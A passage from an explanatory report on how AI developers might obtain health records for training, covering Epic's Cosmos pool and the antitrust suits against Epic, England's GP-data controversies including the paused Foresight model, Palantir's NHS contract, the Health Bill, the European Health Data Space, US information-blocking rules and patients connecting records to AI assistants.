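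The low effort required of hospitals probably matters more. Staff have to match their local codes to standard ones and keep the matches up to date, but the data otherwise flows automatically. There is one contract, and no one has to prepare a new file for each project. When a company asks for 200,000 scans, several offices have to do months of work, and they have to repeat it for the next company.

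Hospitals themselves advertise the access they get to Cosmos in return for contributing records. A hospital with a million patients can study 309 million others without paying a licence fee, and Advocate's announcement emphasises both the size of the pool and the lack of a charge. A doctor with three patients who share a rare condition might find thousands in Cosmos, or use a feature called Look-Alikes to contact doctors treating similar patients. An AI developer can offer hospitals money but not this kind of access, because it has no patients of its own.

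Research access can't explain every hospital's decision, though. Epic counts 250 publications from 71 organisations, while the contract refers to hundreds of participants, so most have apparently published nothing. Those hospitals may value the tools for treating patients, or see little reason to say no.

The rules also forbid users to try to work out which hospital a record came from, or to publish comparisons of hospitals or doctors. This removes a worry that hospitals have about outside research, because a hospital with poor surgical results doesn't have to fear that a rival will find them in Cosmos and publicize them.

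Hospitals' dependence on Epic looks more like a result of Cosmos than a reason for joining it. Texas alleges that hospitals face high costs if they switch to another supplier and higher fees if they don't use Epic exclusively, according to HFMA's *Epic lawsuit filed by Texas aims to help health system finances* (2026). A hospital might therefore join Cosmos to avoid annoying Epic, which favours the project. But the contract lets hospitals stop using Cosmos whenever they like, and some were slow to join. UC Davis joined only in late 2024, although the council had approved access procedures by April 2023. This suggests that Epic's customers can stay out, at least for a while. Once they join, they have another reason to stay with Epic, because a hospital that drops its main record software also loses access to the pool.

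In the earlier invented example of a hospital's finances, sharing data brought the hospital a benefit of $1 million and cost it $4 million, so it needed a payment of more than $3 million. Suppose that Cosmos offers the same benefit, but automatic transfer cuts the cost of preparation from $2 million to $200,000, and the familiar supplier and the ban on comparisons cut the legal and competitive losses from $2 million to $400,000. The total cost is then $600,000, so the hospital gains by joining even without payment. It would also struggle to get paid, because one more hospital would add little to a pool of 2,358.

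Hospitals can therefore join Cosmos and refuse an AI company without contradicting themselves. Joining does weaken the claim that they refuse because they can't accept losing control, since they give up a good deal of it to Epic. The contract doesn't describe the licence as exclusive, so a hospital can apparently still license its own records to someone else. But the hospital already has the benefits of a large pool, so a developer has to offer something more.

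### The lawsuits over Epic's control

Competitors, Texas and the federal government have challenged how Epic handles access to records. Epic has also sued companies that it accuses of taking records by deception.

| Dispute | Main allegation | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Particle Health v. Epic (2024) | Epic used its control of records to keep a rival out of software for insurers | Four of nine claims survived; pending in June 2026 |
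| CureIS v. Epic (2025) | Epic interfered with a rival's customers and disparaged its products | Pending in December 2025 |
| Texas v. Epic (2025) | Epic illegally monopolises record systems and limits parents' access to children's records | Pending in late 2026 |
| Epic and others v. Health Gorilla (2026) | Companies posed as care providers to obtain nearly 300,000 records | Pending in late 2026, with an injunction against one defendant |
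| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Possible antitrust violations in how Epic grants or withholds access | Under way in August 2026 |

Particle Health, a start-up founded in 2018, collects patients' records from many sources for its customers. It also competes with Epic in software that lets insurers review records in bulk. Pennic (2025), in *US Court Allows Particle’s Antitrust Claims Against Epic to Proceed*, reports that Particle's antitrust suit accuses Epic of cutting off some of Particle's customers and offering to restore their access if they dropped Particle. Epic calls the suit baseless and says that Particle obtained confidential records under false pretences, which Particle denies.

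In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed five of the nine claims, including conspiracy and defamation, according to Healthcare Dive. She let Particle continue with three federal monopoly claims and one claim of contract interference. Both companies presented this as a victory. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would break the law if true, so the ruling does little to settle whether Epic did what Particle describes.

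CureIS, a company whose software is used in managed care, filed a similar suit, which the Sequoia Project summarises in *CureIS Healthcare, Inc. vs. Epic Systems Corporation*. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, reported that CureIS also accuses Epic of false advertising and taking its trade secrets.

In the broadest case against Epic, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued the company in December 2025, accusing it of interfering with hospitals' use of their own patient data to block competing software, according to his office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues Major Medical Record Database*. He wants damages and a court order to restore competition. Epic denied all the allegations in January 2026 and said it would ask the court to dismiss the case. It called the claims "pretextual and baseless", according to Medical Economics. The case remains pending, according to The Sequoia Project's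 *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation*.

The FTC's investigation became public in August 2026. Two people familiar with it said the agency had demanded information from other health technology companies about how Epic grants or withholds access to data (Godoy, 2026, *FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say*). Epic replied that it is a leader in exchanging records for patient care and does not behave anticompetitively. The FTC declined to comment.

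### Epic's case on privacy and misuse

Epic's best argument is that easy access to medical records attracts people who lie to get them. The national exchange networks let a doctor in Ohio quickly see what happened to a patient in Texas, but they rely heavily on the person asking to be honest about the reason. If a fake clinic gets into a network and claims to be treating someone, it can collect that person's identifiable records from hospitals that have never heard of the clinic, and nobody can then get the information back.

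In January 2026 Epic sued Health Gorilla, a company that connects others to networks for exchanging medical records, and several of its clients. Trinity Health, UMass Memorial, Reid Health and OCHIN, a non-profit that supplies record systems to clinics, joined the suit. They allege that the clients obtained records on a large scale by using shell companies and fictitious websites to pose as care providers, then marketed the records to lawyers seeking people to join injury claims, according to The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*. The plaintiffs also allege that the clients added junk information to patients' files to make the care look real. A doctor who relied on that information could harm a patient.

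One defendant has partly confirmed this account. According to MedCity News (2026), GuardDog Telehealth admitted in a court filing that it had misrepresented its purpose, and it accepted a permanent injunction. That admission is much stronger evidence than an accusation from Epic, which has a market to protect. The health systems' participation also makes Epic's account more credible, since they are accountable to patients and don't sell competing software.

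The evidence against the other defendants is less clear. Epic accused one of them, SelfRx, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain, but dropped its claims in June 2026. SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). Health Gorilla, which faces the more general charge of letting impostors in, calls the case "an attack on interoperability", meaning the ability of different record systems to exchange data. It argues that Epic should have used the networks' own procedures for resolving disputes. Health API Guy points out in the health data newsletter *Epic v. Health Gorilla* that those procedures make an exception for urgent injunctions, and that GuardDog's agreement to an injunction helps Epic show that the exception applies.

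The Particle case also partly supports Epic. Carequality, which sets rules for exchanging records between networks, found that some of Particle's clients had made improper requests, and imposed a corrective plan on Particle. Buchwald called that step "entirely reasonable", according to *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic's critics would also have blamed it if it had noticed suspicious requests and kept sending records.

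Epic also denies that it hoards data. It told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that hospitals using its software had shared information with almost 1,000 apps for patients 2 billion times in a year. But apps that show patients their own records don't usually compete with Epic for insurers' business.

A company can have a good privacy reason for cutting someone off and also profit from doing so. The details of each decision should help separate the two motives. Privacy would explain Epic's behaviour well if it restored access once a client stopped making false requests, but poorly if, as Particle alleges, it restored access once the client stopped buying from Particle, because changing supplier would not by itself stop a client from making false requests. Internal emails and testimony from former Particle customers could settle this, which is one reason the surviving claims matter.

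Epic's other main defence is that hospitals, not Epic, control access to patient records. This is a reasonable description of the live records a hospital keeps to treat its patients, at least if Texas is wrong about the restrictions and fees. It describes Cosmos less well, because a hospital can't withdraw the records it has contributed or admit an outside company to the pool without Epic's consent.

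The lawsuits are mainly about access to identifiable records for care, insurance and competing software, rather than about Cosmos. If Particle or Texas wins, other companies may find it easier and cheaper to connect to hospitals that use Epic, but a developer that wants to train on those hospitals' records will still have to persuade the hospitals.

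## Why has England struggled to open its national health records?

Epic could pool records from 2,358 hospitals because those hospitals already ran its software. England has struggled to pool its records even though almost everyone there uses the same public health service, the NHS. Governments have been trying since 2013 to gather family doctors' records for research and planning, but two national schemes collapsed before they had built a dataset. In 2025 NHS England also paused an AI project whose researchers had already trained a model on data from 57 million people.

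### One health service, thousands of record holders

Family doctors in England, or general practitioners (GPs), mostly work in small practices that the NHS pays under a national contract. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each practice is the legal controller of its own patients' records. The partners who run the practice decide who may use the records and bear the legal responsibility. Hospital trusts control their own records. The NHS has no central database of patient records, according to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament.

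GP records are especially useful for research because they cover so much of a patient's life. A hospital may have records only from the week of a woman's heart attack, while her GP practice has 20 years of earlier blood pressure readings and prescriptions. In 2024 a review for the government called a central system for giving researchers access to GP data England's "highest data priority", according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

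When a GP practice shares records voluntarily, it sets the terms in a data sharing agreement, often with an integrated care board (ICB), the body that plans and pays for NHS services in an area. A developer who wanted the whole country's GP records this way would need thousands of agreements. The health secretary can avoid this by directing a national body to collect the data, which obliges practices to supply it. GPs therefore don't have a complete veto, but ministers have found this power hard to use when doctors and patients object.

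### care.data and the 2021 plan

The first large attempt was care.data, which NHS England launched in 2013. It planned to extract coded information from every GP practice, link it to hospital records, and let researchers, planners and some companies use the linked data. In January 2014 NHS England sent households a leaflet that did not name the scheme or include an opt-out form, and many people never noticed it. The next month NHS England postponed the extraction. Newspapers also reported that an NHS body had earlier supplied hospital records to a society of actuaries, who used them to study insurance risks. The government closed care.data in July 2016, after Fiona Caldicott reviewed consent and opt-outs.

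In May 2021 the NHS announced a similar plan, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, and gave patients about six weeks to opt out before collection began. Doctors and campaigners objected, and the government delayed the start date, then dropped it. The national opt-out rate rose from below 1 percent to above 5 percent, according to a minister's letter described in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a population of 57 million, that increase is more than two million people. In *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (National Data Guardian, 2023), Nicola Byrne, Caldicott's successor as National Data Guardian, called the plan well-intentioned while discussing the NHS's "high-profile setbacks and failures".

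Both times, the government told patients late and described the future users and purposes of the data so broadly that people could not tell what they were agreeing to. The British focus groups that Kuo and colleagues ran in 2024 were uneasy about a general research database for the same reason. Legal risk explains little of England's difficulty, because the government had the power to collect the data in both cases.

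### Foresight

During the pandemic, the NHS collected GP records nationally for Covid-19 research. The collection holds the coded medical history of every patient who had not opted out through their practice, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint the campaign group medConfidential wrote for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

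Researchers at University College London and King's College London used this data, along with hospital admissions and vaccination records, to train an AI model called Foresight. They treated each patient's history as a timeline of events, such as a diabetes diagnosis, then a prescription, then a hospital stay. The model learned to predict the next event, much as ChatGPT learns to predict the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the training data at over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. That is about 175 events per person.

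The researchers had a good reason to want everyone's records. Pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'* reports that Chris Tomlinson, one of the project's leaders, said minority groups and people with rare diseases are often left out of smaller datasets. An earlier version of Foresight had run in two London hospital trusts, according to King's College London's *AI to predict healthcare needs*. A condition that affects one person in 100,000 might affect only a few people in a trust's records but about 570 nationally.

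The project also met several conditions that cautious data holders usually set. The developers were academics, and the records had no names. The data and the model stayed inside NHS England's secure data environment. Amazon's cloud business and the software company Databricks supplied computing power, but NHS England says they never had access to the data or the model. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (May 2025) reported that the work was limited to Covid-19 research.

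About a month later, the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body, objected, saying they had not known that anyone was using the pandemic data to train an AI model. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, said GPs wanted to be sure that data "isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The two organisations' joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England defended its "strict governance and controls" but agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, Pulse reported.

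Whether Foresight counted as Covid research is debatable. NHS England said the aim was to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, and infections and vaccinations affected most people in the period the data covered. But the researchers also hoped to predict heart attacks and new diagnoses of all kinds, which sounds much more like a general medical model that happened to use pandemic data.

medConfidential's complaint, dated 6 July 2025, was more about how the project got approval. In 2020 NHS Digital, a body that later merged into NHS England, had approved a broad programme on Covid and heart disease led by Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity. The complaint alleges that HDR UK then approved more than 100 further projects under that programme itself, including Foresight, which began in 2023. NHS England had promised that an independent advisory group would review such projects,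 and that a second group, with BMA and RCGP members, would review any that used GP data. medConfidential could find no sign in the minutes that either group had considered Foresight.

NHS England's actions partly support the complaint. According to medConfidential's account of the minutes, NHS England ended HDR UK's separate approval route in early June, when it suspended Foresight. A week later the advisory group examined the pending projects that HDR UK had approved and declined to support most of them. This suggests that the ordinary process was stricter, though it doesn't prove that Foresight was unlawful.

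medConfidential also disputes that removing names made the records anonymous. If a woman has given birth three times, the dates of the births may be enough to single her out, and anyone who recognised her could then read the rest of her timeline. NHS England's reply would presumably be that only approved researchers could see the timelines. That is a reasonable protection for the records, but it leaves open what the model itself had memorised, and medConfidential says the team had not assessed how to check this.

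Patients who had used the national opt-out were not necessarily excluded from Foresight. During the pandemic the NHS could lawfully set that opt-out aside for Covid work, and only an opt-out made through a GP practice kept a record out of the GP dataset. If Foresight was not really Covid work, the exception may not have covered it. In *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential argues that offering people a choice and then using their data anyway "poisons trust" in later projects.

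There is still little evidence of how well Foresight works. NHS England's page has described the project as paused since at least July 2025. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that the team's 2026 preprint contains no outputs from the model, because the researchers had not asked for any to be checked and released before the pause. If so, the pause may be preventing them from publishing their results, and two cabinet ministers praised the model in 2025 without any public measure of its accuracy. Neither NHS England's investigation report nor any ICO decision on the complaint appears to be public.

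Foresight is good evidence that doctors' organisations don't object only to companies. No company was asking for the records, and nobody was taking copies away, so neither commercial profit nor a loss of physical control explains the objection well. The GPs complained that someone had changed the data's purpose without asking them. Their complaint might reflect concern for patients, who had been told the data was for Covid, or a wish to protect the profession's say over GP records. The two motives are hard to separate because the review process that medConfidential says the project bypassed was also the doctors' own route for objecting.

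### GP data as a bargaining tool

In May 2026 the BMA openly used GP data as leverage. The government had imposed a new national contract on GPs in April, after almost 17,000 of them voted against it in a BMA referendum. The union objected that practices would have to offer unlimited same-day access for urgent needs and could no longer cap consultation requests when they were full.

The BMA responded by urging GP practices to tell their integrated care boards that the practices would stop honouring voluntary agreements to share data for secondary use, and to forward any new requests to the union. Tonkin (2026) writes in *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data* that the union hoped to show the government how much the health service relies on GP data. Katie Bramall, who chairs the BMA's GP committee, had earlier told a webinar that action on data would put "a spanner in the works", according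 to Pulse's *GPs will not have data controller role within NHS single patient record*.

The GPs threatened to withhold data more plainly than the hospitals that dealt with Paige and Sensyne ever did, but they were bargaining over their working conditions, not the price of the records. Most of the pressure fell on NHS planners. An AI developer or researcher who depended on one of those agreements could also have lost access, and would have had nothing to offer that could settle the dispute. Practices still had to supply data that the law required, and Bramall said the action would not affect patients' care.

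The BMA also gave privacy reasons, saying that patient groups would probably welcome the action because of concerns about the software company Palantir and the leak of UK Biobank's data (BMA, 2026). Those concerns may be sincere, but the timing suggests that the contract mattered more. GPs acting mainly on privacy grounds would have had little reason to present the refusal as a month of action over a contract. The action also makes it easier for ministers to dismiss the BMA's other privacy objections as bargaining, including some that deserve an answer. The Foresight objection is harder to dismiss as bargaining because the RCGP, which does not negotiate GPs' contracts, joined it.

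### Palantir's platform

Palantir is an American company known for its work with intelligence agencies and armed forces. In November 2023 NHS England chose a group of companies led by Palantir to build the Federated Data Platform, under a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. The platform connects data that hospitals keep in separate systems, so a hospital can, for example, match patients on its waiting list to free operating theatres. Each trust or integrated care board controls its own version, and NHS England runs a national one that receives data without names or NHS numbers.

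Palantir is only a data processor, so it may run software on the records for NHS bodies but not train its own AI products on them. Critics still worry about its role. Ali points out that US authorities could require Palantir, as an American company, to hand over data it holds in Britain. Powell lists other concerns, including whether the original procurement was fair and how hard it would be to change supplier later.

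NHS England said it would keep GP records out of the national platform, and that local versions would hold them only if practices agreed. Ali reports claims from Medact, a health campaign charity, that some ICBs have told analysts to load GP records anyway, relying on vague wording in existing agreements. If so, a practice that signed an agreement years ago for local planning may now be supplying records to a platform it would have refused. That would also help explain why the BMA targeted data sharing agreements in its action.

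People also disagree about how much the platform has achieved. Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims*, reports NHS figures given in response to findings of "no improvement". They show that a hospital tool on the platform cut delays by as much as 28 percent. An "as much as" figure usually describes the best result, so it is weak evidence about the average hospital. An independent review led by Imperial College London is due to finish in 2029.

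On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith announced a two-year extension of Palantir's contract, to March 2029, although two parliamentary committees had recommended letting it end in March 2027. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Formal procurement for a replacement will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). If it starts after September 2027, it will finish after Palantir's contract ends. The Imperial review will also come too late to help much with the choice of a new supplier. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid.

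Ministers reportedly thought it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, replied for the campaign group Foxglove that the contract requires Palantir to help for up to 24 months after the contract ends. That is a strong objection to the ministers' stated reason, though they might still prefer a working contract to help from a departing supplier. Of the two main groups of critics, Good Law Project celebrated the end date in *WIN* (2026), while Doctors’ Association UK called the extension "a missed opportunity" in *Palantir* (2026).

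Some patients have responded by opting out. In a letter of 21 August 2026, Frith told MPs that about 60,000 more people had used the national opt-out in four months. The number had also risen by about 20,000 when the NHS announced the platform in 2023. He attributed the new rise to media interest but also wrote that he was worried about mistrust of Palantir. The 60,000 are about 0.1 percent of England's population, and far fewer than opted out in 2021.

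Patients who opt out because of Palantir may not be getting what they wanted. The national opt-out covers research and planning, but it does not stop a hospital from using Palantir's software to arrange a patient's treatment. Opting out therefore mostly withdraws their records from medical researchers who have no connection with the company.

### The Health Bill and the single patient record

The government is now seeking clearer powers over records through its Health Bill, introduced on 14 May 2026, which would allow a single patient record combining a person's GP, hospital and social care information. According to *The Single Patient Record*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, the Bill lets the health secretary make regulations that could require organisations to share data, fine those that refuse, and set aside the usual duty of confidentiality for these uses, though the Bill doesn't create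 the record itself.

The UK government justifies a single patient record mainly on grounds of care. Its fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026) cites an inquiry into the deaths of 611 women during pregnancy or in the following year. In nearly half the deaths, a significant factor was that the services treating the woman had not shared important information. The government also held discussions with 2,000 members of the public, most of whom favoured a single record. It plans to let all patients see a core set of their data from 2028 and to have the full record in place by 2030, with several suppliers and no dominant one. The LGA, the association of local councils, also supports the idea in *Health Bill, Second Reading, House of Commons, 1 June 2026* (2026).

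Most critics accept that emergency doctors should be able to see a patient's history, but they object to the lack of limits on who else might use the record. The BMA says that hospitals can already view live GP records, and it wants the NHS App to show patients who has opened their records and why. medConfidential's *Health Bill* (2026) proposed an amendment stating that the record exists "to process patient information for patient care".

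According to the fact sheet, the Bill creates no new legal route to the data for research or planning. A researcher or developer would still need an existing one, such as the approval process that the Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on. But the Bill could change who decides whether to supply the data, so this important safeguard may matter less than it seems. Today, a developer with a lawful basis for using a million patients' GP records may still have to persuade hundreds of practices to supply them. If the same information were in the single record, the developer might need the agreement of only one operator, and a practice could no longer block access by refusing.

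Control of the record is therefore the main unresolved issue. In May 2025, NHS England committee members agreed that it would "not be appropriate" for GPs to be its controller, according to minutes obtained by medConfidential through a freedom of information request and reported by Pulse. They wanted the NHS to be the controller, with patients somehow owning their records. But according to Leiu's *Health Bill*, the Bill would also abolish NHS England and give most of its functions to the health secretary and the ICBs, so the decision could end up with a minister or a body that answers to one.

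In June 2026 a health minister said the government had not decided who would control the data in the single record. Her starting position, in *Medical Records* (Merron, 2026), was that practices would remain controllers of the data they hold and share, and that the record's operator would also become a controller wherever it decided how and why to use the data. GPs might therefore lose most of their control over the copied data, even if they still controlled the originals.

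| Where the records are | Who controls or runs it | Are GP records included? |
|---|---|---|
| A practice's own system | The practice | Yes |
| A local version of Palantir's platform | The hospital trust or ICB | Only if practices agree |
| The national version of Palantir's platform | NHS England | No, according to NHS England |
| The single patient record | Undecided | Yes, and regulations could make sharing compulsory |

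Some GPs might welcome the change. Azeem Majeed, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, told Pulse that practices can't realistically oversee a record that extends far beyond their own work, and that a central controller would relieve them of legal and financial risk. But he warned that patients might trust their GPs less if other people could use the records without enough oversight. The BMA's Mark Coley wants GPs to remain controllers of the GP record so they can speak for patients when others ask to use it.

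The government is also setting up a Health Data Research Service, meant to give researchers one place to apply for national health data. The investment in health data research is £600 million, according to pharmaphorum, though medConfidential says the service has funding for only five years. The service could spare researchers a lot of paperwork, but it can't offer GP records until someone with the authority to release them agrees. The Health Bill could make that agreement easier to get, though ministers present it mainly as a way to improve care. The European Union has gone further with its European Health Data Space, which will require data holders to make records available for research.

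The Bill has not yet become law. The Commons scheduled the Bill's final stages there for 7 and 8 September 2026, according to the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026). It had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by late October, when the Health Foundation published another briefing. On 1 December, PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) was still calling for patient rights and open standards to be written into the text. Pulse reported Bramall's prediction that the Lords "will stop this". If they don't, ministers will have to consult on the regulations and win votes in both Houses before they can compel any practice to share its records. They would also need to keep patients' trust, because practices compelled to share records can still tell their patients how to opt out of research, as the BMA did in May.

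## Can developers get the data without the hospital's agreement?

England's Health Bill could let ministers compel GP practices to share patient records. The European Union has passed a law that will compel most hospitals, insurers and disease registries to do so from 2029. Developers can also try to bypass a hospital by asking its patients for their records, selling it software, or buying data from the companies that handle its bills. Several of these routes let a developer's software read a record but don't let the developer train a model on it.

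| Route | What the developer can reach | Can it train a model? |
|---|---|---|
| European Health Data Space, from 2029 | Anonymised or coded records in a secure environment | Yes, with a permit, though taking the model out may be difficult |
| US information-blocking rules | Identifiable records, for uses the law already allows | The rules give no clear right to |
| Patients' own access | One person's record at a time | Only if the patient agrees |
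| Tools that hospitals use | Whatever staff enter or connect | Only if the contract allows it |
| Brokers and insurers' claims | De-identified bills and prescriptions | Depends on the licence |

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's Regulation 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, requires data holders to supply records for secondary use when a public agency called a health data access body requests them. The duty covers electronic health records, insurers' reimbursement claims, genomes, and data from medical devices, clinical trials and biobanks. Individuals are exempt, as are businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, so many small medical practices will not have to supply anything unless their country extends the duty to them.

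Suppose the company that wanted 200,000 chest scans applies for them in 2030:

1. It sends an application to the access body, explaining what it will do with the scans, who will benefit and why it needs them.
2. The access body decides within three months, or six if it needs longer.
3. If it grants a permit, it asks the hospital for the data. The hospital has three months, which the access body can extend to six.
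4. The access body makes the records available in a secure environment, normally within two months of receiving them.

The whole process could therefore take eight months, or 14 with both extensions. That is not obviously faster than the Australian custodians' 12 months for a complex request. The main difference is that the hospital can't end the process by saying no. A hospital with its own secure environment can ask for "trusted" status and assess applications itself, but the access body makes the final decision.

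Training and testing AI systems is a permitted purpose if it forms part of health research meant to benefit people such as patients and clinicians. Both companies and universities can apply. A developer that wanted scans to build a cancer detector should qualify fairly easily. One that wanted the same scans to improve a general-purpose chatbot would find it harder, because it would have to show that the data was necessary and proportionate for a health purpose. The regulation bans using the data for marketing, setting insurance premiums or making decisions about job offers.

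Access bodies provide anonymised data by default. A developer that needs to follow patients over time can ask for coded records, but only the access body or a trusted third party may hold the key that links the codes to people. Users may download only non-personal data from the environment. A trained model might not count as non-personal, because it can retain details of individual patients. A company could therefore have a legal right to train a detector but be unable to download and sell it. The Commission has until March 2027 to set technical requirements for the environments, which may clarify this.

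Hospitals also lose most of their bargaining power. A hospital can charge for the cost of preparing the records, but not for what they are worth to the developer. In the earlier decision rule, the payment would cover c, the cost of preparation, but not k, the business lost to competitors. Nor can a hospital refuse just because its data is a trade secret. It can identify the sensitive parts and explain why they need protection, but the access body decides what to do. The access body must refuse the developer only if it can't satisfactorily address a serious risk to those secrets.

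A holder that fails to supply data faces a fine of up to €10 million or, for a business, 2 percent of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. An access body can also charge a penalty for each day of delay and bar a repeat offender from applying for other holders' data for up to five years. But each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, and many European hospitals are public. A public hospital that delays may therefore face much less pressure to supply data than a private one.

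Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason. This keeps their identifiable data out of permits approved afterwards but doesn't affect permits already issued, which can last ten years and be renewed once for up to ten more. Countries may also let some public bodies use the data despite the opt-out, for instance for research of important public interest. An ordinary commercial developer could not use that exception on its own behalf.

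Under the text adopted in February 2025, the duty to supply most kinds of data begins on 26 March 2029. In March 2031, it extends to genomes, clinical trials, research cohorts and data on social and environmental influences. The EU could still change these dates.

Once the system is running, access bodies will have to publish their permits and refusals, with reasons, within 30 working days. Every two years, they must also report the average wait for data. This should come close to the public register that the German experts wanted, although it will record the access bodies' refusals and not those hospitals would have made if they had a choice.

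### What Finland's experience suggests

Finland has run a similar system since 2020. Its permit authority, Findata, has three months to decide on a complete application, can extend that by three more, and should deliver the data within 60 working days of granting a permit. Finnish researchers have complained about delays, costs, and the requirement to work in approved secure environments, which makes it harder to collaborate with colleagues abroad.

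When Findata opened, it charged applicants in the EU €1,000 for a permit and €115 an hour for preparing data. At those rates, a dataset that took 100 hours to prepare would have cost €12,500, plus any charges from the original holders and the fee for the secure environment. A company could easily afford this, but a doctoral student might not be able to.

Findata shows that one agency can collect records from many holders without negotiating with each. It is weaker evidence about access for AI training, because Finland's 2019 law let companies get permits for individual records for scientific research but only summary statistics for product development. The European regulation will allow many requests that Findata was not set up to grant.

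### US information-blocking rules

The United States has no comparable national duty to supply data for research. The closest equivalent is the ban on information blocking that Congress passed in 2016. According to *Information Blocking*, a page from ONC, the federal office that regulates health software, the ban prohibits practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires them or an exception applies. It applies to health care providers, developers of certified health software, and the networks through which providers exchange records.

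Software developers and networks can be fined up to $1 million per violation of the ban on information blocking, according to a September 2025 alert from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2025). Hospitals don't face these fines but can lose part of an annual increase in their Medicare payments. In 2024 HHS put the median loss at about $394,000 per hospital. The ban is also easier for hospitals to satisfy, because a provider breaks it only if it knows that a practice is unreasonable, while a software company can also be liable for what it should have known (McDermott law firm, *HHS announces information blocking enforcement “crackdown”*).

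For years the government did little to enforce the ban. It had received nearly 1,600 complaints by February 2026 but had taken no enforcement action since 2021, according to Pitman and Franco's *The Wait Is Over* (2026) in Birmingham Medical News. The health secretary ordered a crackdown in September 2025, and by February 2026 investigations were under way, the two lawyers told their clients in the article. Later that year, the national coordinator, Thomas Keane, told a health technology conference that his office was sending notices to software developers accused of blocking, Healthcare Dive (2026) reported. Because the law doesn't define a single instance of blocking, he said, "in theory, the penalties could be quite large." But a developer that receives a notice can dispute it and then gets a chance to correct the problem before losing its certification.

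The government has been slower to tighten the rules themselves. In December 2025 it proposed narrowing some of the exceptions (McDermott, *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions*). The final rule, issued in October 2026, cut 14 of the 60 requirements for certified software but put off the decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for records vendors, had raised concerns about the proposed information blocking changes and welcomed the delay.

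Refusing to supply AI training data probably doesn't count as information blocking in most cases. The ban on information blocking covers only identifiable electronic records of the kind used to make decisions about patients, according to ONC's *Understanding Electronic Health Information (EHI)*, so a request for de-identified scans falls outside it. If the company asks for identifiable scans instead, HIPAA usually requires the patients' authorization, and withholding records because the law forbids their release isn't information blocking.

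A developer would have a better argument if an ethics board had approved research on identifiable records without patients' authorization. HIPAA permits a hospital to release records for such a study but doesn't require it to. The developer could claim that a refusal interferes with a lawful use of the records. Regulators would have to show that the hospital knew its refusal was unreasonable, which would be hard if its privacy officer had recorded a plausible security concern. No regulator appears to have brought such a case.

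The rules are more useful to developers whose software only needs to read records. According to ONC's *Information Blocking Bootcamp 201* (2026), the government added guidance in December 2025 that interfering with access by automated tools, including AI agents, could be information blocking. A hospital that blocked every AI agent, including one that a patient had authorised to collect her own results, could therefore be violating the rules. But the agent's developer would need the patient's permission to train on those results.

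### Patients who fetch their own records

HIPAA gives patients a right to their own records, and a hospital can't refuse a patient's request merely because it dislikes the company that will receive them. A patient can select her hospital in an app, log in through the hospital's patient portal and approve the connection. The hospital's system then sends the app her diagnoses, test results and prescriptions in a standard format.

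A new federal rule should let patients get their records faster. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that hospitals will have to answer patients' requests within 15 days, down from 30, with one possible extension of 30 days. They will also have to send records to personal health apps for free. The definition of an electronic record includes images, laboratory results and billing data. Hospitals must comply by mid-July 2027, 240 days after the rule's scheduled publication on 19 November 2026.

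AI companies began offering such connections in January 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which connects to American medical records through a company called b.well. Anthropic announced that month that paying subscribers in the US could connect their records to its assistant, Claude, through a service called HealthEx. Both companies said they would not train their models on this data. OpenAI also keeps health conversations in a separate part of ChatGPT and promised not to train its foundation models on them.

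These are company policies, and companies can change them. HIPAA generally stops applying once a record reaches an app that the patient chose, because the app's maker isn't working for the hospital. Regulators could still act against a company that broke its promise, but a company that openly changed its terms and asked users to agree would be in a stronger position.

People also put medical information into ordinary chats. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI and Anthropic have let consumer users decide whether the company can train on their ordinary chats. A patient who pastes in a blood test with training switched on may therefore, possibly without realising it, give a developer data that her hospital would have refused to supply.

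Even with everyone's permission, patients would be a poor substitute for a hospital's archive. If one connected user in 50 has had a chest scan, a developer would need ten million users to agree to get scans from 200,000 people. The sample would also be badly skewed, because patients who have already died of lung cancer can't connect their records, and those are some of the cases a cancer detector most needs. Chats can also lack the diagnosis, since a user may describe a worrying cough and never tell the assistant what the doctor found.

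### Tools that hospitals already use

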